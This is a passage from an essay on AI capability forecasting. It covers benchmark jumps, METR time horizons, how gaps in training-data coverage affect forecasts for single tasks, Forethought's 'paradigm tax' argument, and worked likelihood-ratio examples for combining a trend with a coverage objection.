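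Low scores above zero are only a little more informative. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the fourth and hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and Claude Fable 5 scored 88%. Anthropic released the two models less than seven months apart. The higher score is for a second version of the tier, so the two may not be strictly comparable, but if they are, the odds of success rose more than sixtyfold. On the Remote Labor Index of freelance projects, the odds rose about sevenfold in eight months, also from a score below 10%. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to above 60% in six months.

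A forecaster who knew that mathematics is easy to check and freelance work is not would have had a better chance of guessing which of the two would improve faster. Erdil recommends reasoning from requirements in cases like this. But the forecaster still couldn't have used that knowledge to predict the size of either jump.

### Why an overall trend says little about one task

If nine kinds of task improve from 40% to 60% and a tenth stays at zero, the average rises from 36% to 54%. Someone who sees only the average can't tell that one kind of task hasn't improved. In Hutter's model of a learner that memorises, you can't tell which items the learner still gets wrong even from a perfectly smooth curve. The Epoch index is more complicated than an average, but it too can rise while some abilities don't improve.

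In METR's tests, GPT-5 had a time horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, which implies a success rate of about 50% on tasks that take a person around two hours. Among tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For most of these tasks, the horizon gave a forecast of about 50% when the actual success rate was close to 0% or 100%. Knowing about the particular task therefore helps most when the task's length is near the model's horizon.

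The index has the same weakness when forecasters use it to predict a single benchmark. Around the start of 2026, one forecaster estimated that an index score of 169 would correspond to about 85% on FrontierMath's three easier tiers. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on those tiers with an index score of only 162.5. The index rises 14 points a year, so the 6.5-point gap amounts to almost six months of progress.

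The gap is larger between software and other fields. METR found that time horizons grew exponentially in several fields but differed widely between them, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. Most of METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and worse still when people judged the whole result.

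*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong found that a high score on the Epoch index didn't guarantee good office work.

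Missing data may not be the cause of these failures, since plenty of philosophy is online, as are many AI benchmarks and the papers that describe them. The training data may still lack examples of someone choosing between ten possible tests and explaining why nine aren't worth building. Developers also can't easily score such a choice, so, as with office work, it is hard to tell whether the failures come from missing data or from the difficulty of scoring.

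### The case that scale can't replace efficient learning

Some sceptics think these gaps will last because AI learns too slowly. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, an essay from November 2025, puts the chance of artificial general intelligence by the end of 2032 at well under 0.1%. Its main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated recordings of human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. A person who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have about 23 years of practice, so AlphaStar needed over 2,500 times as much.

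According to the essay, companies can't make up such a difference with more data, because for most skills the data doesn't exist. Hardly any recordings of psychotherapy are available because of privacy, and important negotiations happen behind closed doors. Some factory tools appear in few videos or none. Skills also have to change with the world. Top StarCraft players may have learned AlphaStar's habits and begun to beat it, while AlphaStar couldn't adapt because its weights no longer changed.

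The essay also cites a physical limit. The philosopher Toby Ord calculated that if companies expanded reinforcement learning by the same factor again as they already had, they would need a million new data centres and five times the electricity the world generates in a year.

The essay said that after trillions of words of output, there was "not one example" of a language model producing a correct and novel idea in any academic field. Six months later, a model disproved the unit distance conjecture. The essay also said that progress from scaling was slowing, but the Epoch index rose by about 21 points in the following year, faster than before. Ord's calculation may be right, but progress evidently didn't depend on repeating that particular expansion.

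The argument about efficiency has held up better. Robots still need far more recorded practice than children do, and nobody has shown that a model can become a good therapist without data from therapy. The best counterexample is GPT-6 Astra, which learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most human testers, although OpenAI may have trained it on many similar games. The forecast for 2032 is still unresolved. But inefficient learning has turned out not to mean that models can't produce anything new.

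### Data gaps as a tax

Forethought accepts much of this diagnosis but reaches nearly the opposite forecast. Its essay is about a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve AI software so quickly that progress accelerates without more hardware. This would start roughly when a company's AI could make as much research progress alone as its human researchers could alone. Forethought expects AI at that point to be faster and more numerous than people but still worse at learning from small amounts of data.

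This weakness creates what Forethought calls a "paradigm tax". A model is good at today's AI research partly because people have written a lot about today's methods. When AI invents a replacement for the Transformer, no such writing will exist. A model may therefore understand its own invention less well than the method it replaced, and could drop back below human level as a researcher. Training the next model on the paper that announces the invention won't make up for the missing writing.

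When a new method has few training examples, companies can have AI write millions more, although models often learn less well from artificial data than from human writing. They can also develop better ways to learn from few examples. Either approach takes time and computing power. If companies avoid promising inventions because of this extra work, that slows progress as well.

Forethought argues that slowing progress by a constant factor can't stop it from accelerating. As an illustration, suppose each major advance takes two-thirds as long as the one before.

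| | First advance | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 12 months | 8 months | 5.3 months |
| Every advance takes 50% longer | 18 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| The tax grows, so advances take 1.5, 2.25 and 3.375 times as long | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months |

In the middle row everything arrives later, but each step is still shorter than the last. The bottom row shows that if each new method were harder to learn without human writing than the previous one, the tax could cancel the acceleration. The argument therefore depends on a steady tax, which Forethought expects because every new method arrives without a body of writing about it. Once AI learns as efficiently as people do, the tax disappears. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the whole process take more than twice as long.

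This estimate is a judgement about a situation that hasn't occurred. Forethought is also less confident about the earlier stage, in which AI catches up with human researchers. The training data contains plenty of code but far fewer examples of good judgement about what to research, and the models' failure to design useful tests for METR suggests that the shortage is real. If skills from reinforcement learning keep transferring poorly, companies may have to build training data for most parts of a researcher's work, which could cause a significant delay.

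Newsroom America reports that another METR study from November 2026 found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

### A worked forecast

A forecaster who has a trend and a coverage objection needs a way to combine them. One way is to turn the trend's forecast into odds and multiply by a *likelihood ratio*:

new odds = old odds × (how common such a data gap is among tasks that AI masters in time) / (how common it is among tasks that AI doesn't master in time)

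All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a trend gives a 60% chance that AI will do a certain office task as well as a professional within two years. The odds are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The forecaster then learns that the training data contains almost no record of how people do the task, and thinks that such gaps are half as common among successes as among failures. The ratio is 0.5, so

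1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and 0.75 / 1.75 ≈ 43%

Now suppose a computer can score the task, so developers could produce the missing practice within a few months. The gap then says little about what will happen in two years, and the forecaster uses a ratio of 0.9:

1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, and 1.35 / 2.35 ≈ 57%

The same ratio has less effect, in percentage points, when the trend is already decisive.

| Forecast from the trend | With a ratio of 0.5 | With a ratio of 0.9 |
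|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 9% |
| 60% | 43% | 57% |
| 95% | 90% | 94% |

The sceptical essay gives 0.1% as an upper limit for general intelligence. To get there from 60%, a forecaster would need a ratio of about 1/1,500, meaning that data gaps are about 1,500 times as common among failures as among successes. No record of past forecasts comes close to supporting that, so anyone who holds such a view needs other reasons for it.

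Often the forecaster doesn't know whether anyone will supply the data. If the ratio is 0.9 when they do and 0.3 when they don't, the forecasts are 57% and 31%. If both cases are equally likely, the overall forecast is 44%. A single ratio of 0.5 gives almost the same answer, but now the forecaster knows to find out whether anyone will supply the data. A news report that a company has started buying demonstrations of the task would move the forecast towards 57%.

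### Where the ratio comes from

Ideally, the ratio would come from a count of past tasks. For example, the trend might have given 60% for each of 100 tasks, and AI might have mastered 60 of them in time. If 18 of the 60 successes and 24 of the 40 failures had thin coverage at the start, the shares are 30% and 60%, and the ratio is 0.5. The count also gives the revised estimates directly. AI mastered 18 of the 42 thinly covered tasks, or 43%, and 42 of the other 58, or 72%. In this example, a forecaster should therefore raise the estimate for a well-covered task, as Erdil did for science.

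Nobody has published such a count, so forecasters have to guess, and they can easily count the same evidence twice. The trend on the Remote Labor Index comes from freelance projects whose steps mostly went unrecorded, so it already reflects the effect of missing records. A forecaster who extends it to a similar project should therefore use a ratio close to 1 instead of lowering the estimate again. A forecaster who extends METR's software trend to psychotherapy should use a much lower ratio, because therapy lacks the plentiful data and automatic scoring that software has.

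The well-known cases don't show how often coverage arguments fail, because people don't hear about a random sample of predictions. A confident statement that AI will never do something becomes famous when AI does it, as happened with LeCun's claim about an object on a table. People have little reason to write about a correct prediction that AI would still be bad at some obscure task two years later. Suppose coverage arguments led to 100 predictions of failure, and 70 were right. If two-thirds of the wrong predictions became famous but only a tenth of the right ones did, people would remember 20 wrong predictions and 7 right ones. They would think the argument failed 74% of the time, when it failed 30% of the time.

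Publicity can also affect whether models later succeed at a task. The prompts for Alexander's bet and the full wine glass were public long enough that developers could have trained on them. A task that gets no attention online is unlikely to get such training, so its data gap may last longer.

Other habits bias the record in the opposite direction. People who design benchmarks look for tasks that current models fail, and critics publish the failures they find. A collection of these failures makes coverage arguments look very reliable when it is first published. Forecasts can also be too pessimistic without anyone famously saying that AI will "never" do a task, as with the experts who expected AI to take until after 2030 to match a top team on the virology test.

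Forecasts registered in advance avoid some of this, because the failed ones stay on record. Epoch AI describes a survey by AI Digest that collected predictions about AI in 2025. Half the questions were about benchmarks related to AI research, and half were about effects on the world, such as cyberattacks and company revenue. The respondents were mostly junior and expected advanced AI fairly soon, so their record may not apply to forecasters in general.

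State of AI Report's *Predictions* grades 57 forecasts from this annual review. Counting a partial success as half, about 60% came true, as did 63% of the 16 about research. The misses were more often wrong about timing than about direction. In 2023, for example, the review predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a single model. This was graded a miss a year later, but it happened after that. A one-year deadline favors people who predict that something won't happen, so judging from one-year predictions will make coverage arguments look stronger than they would over five years.
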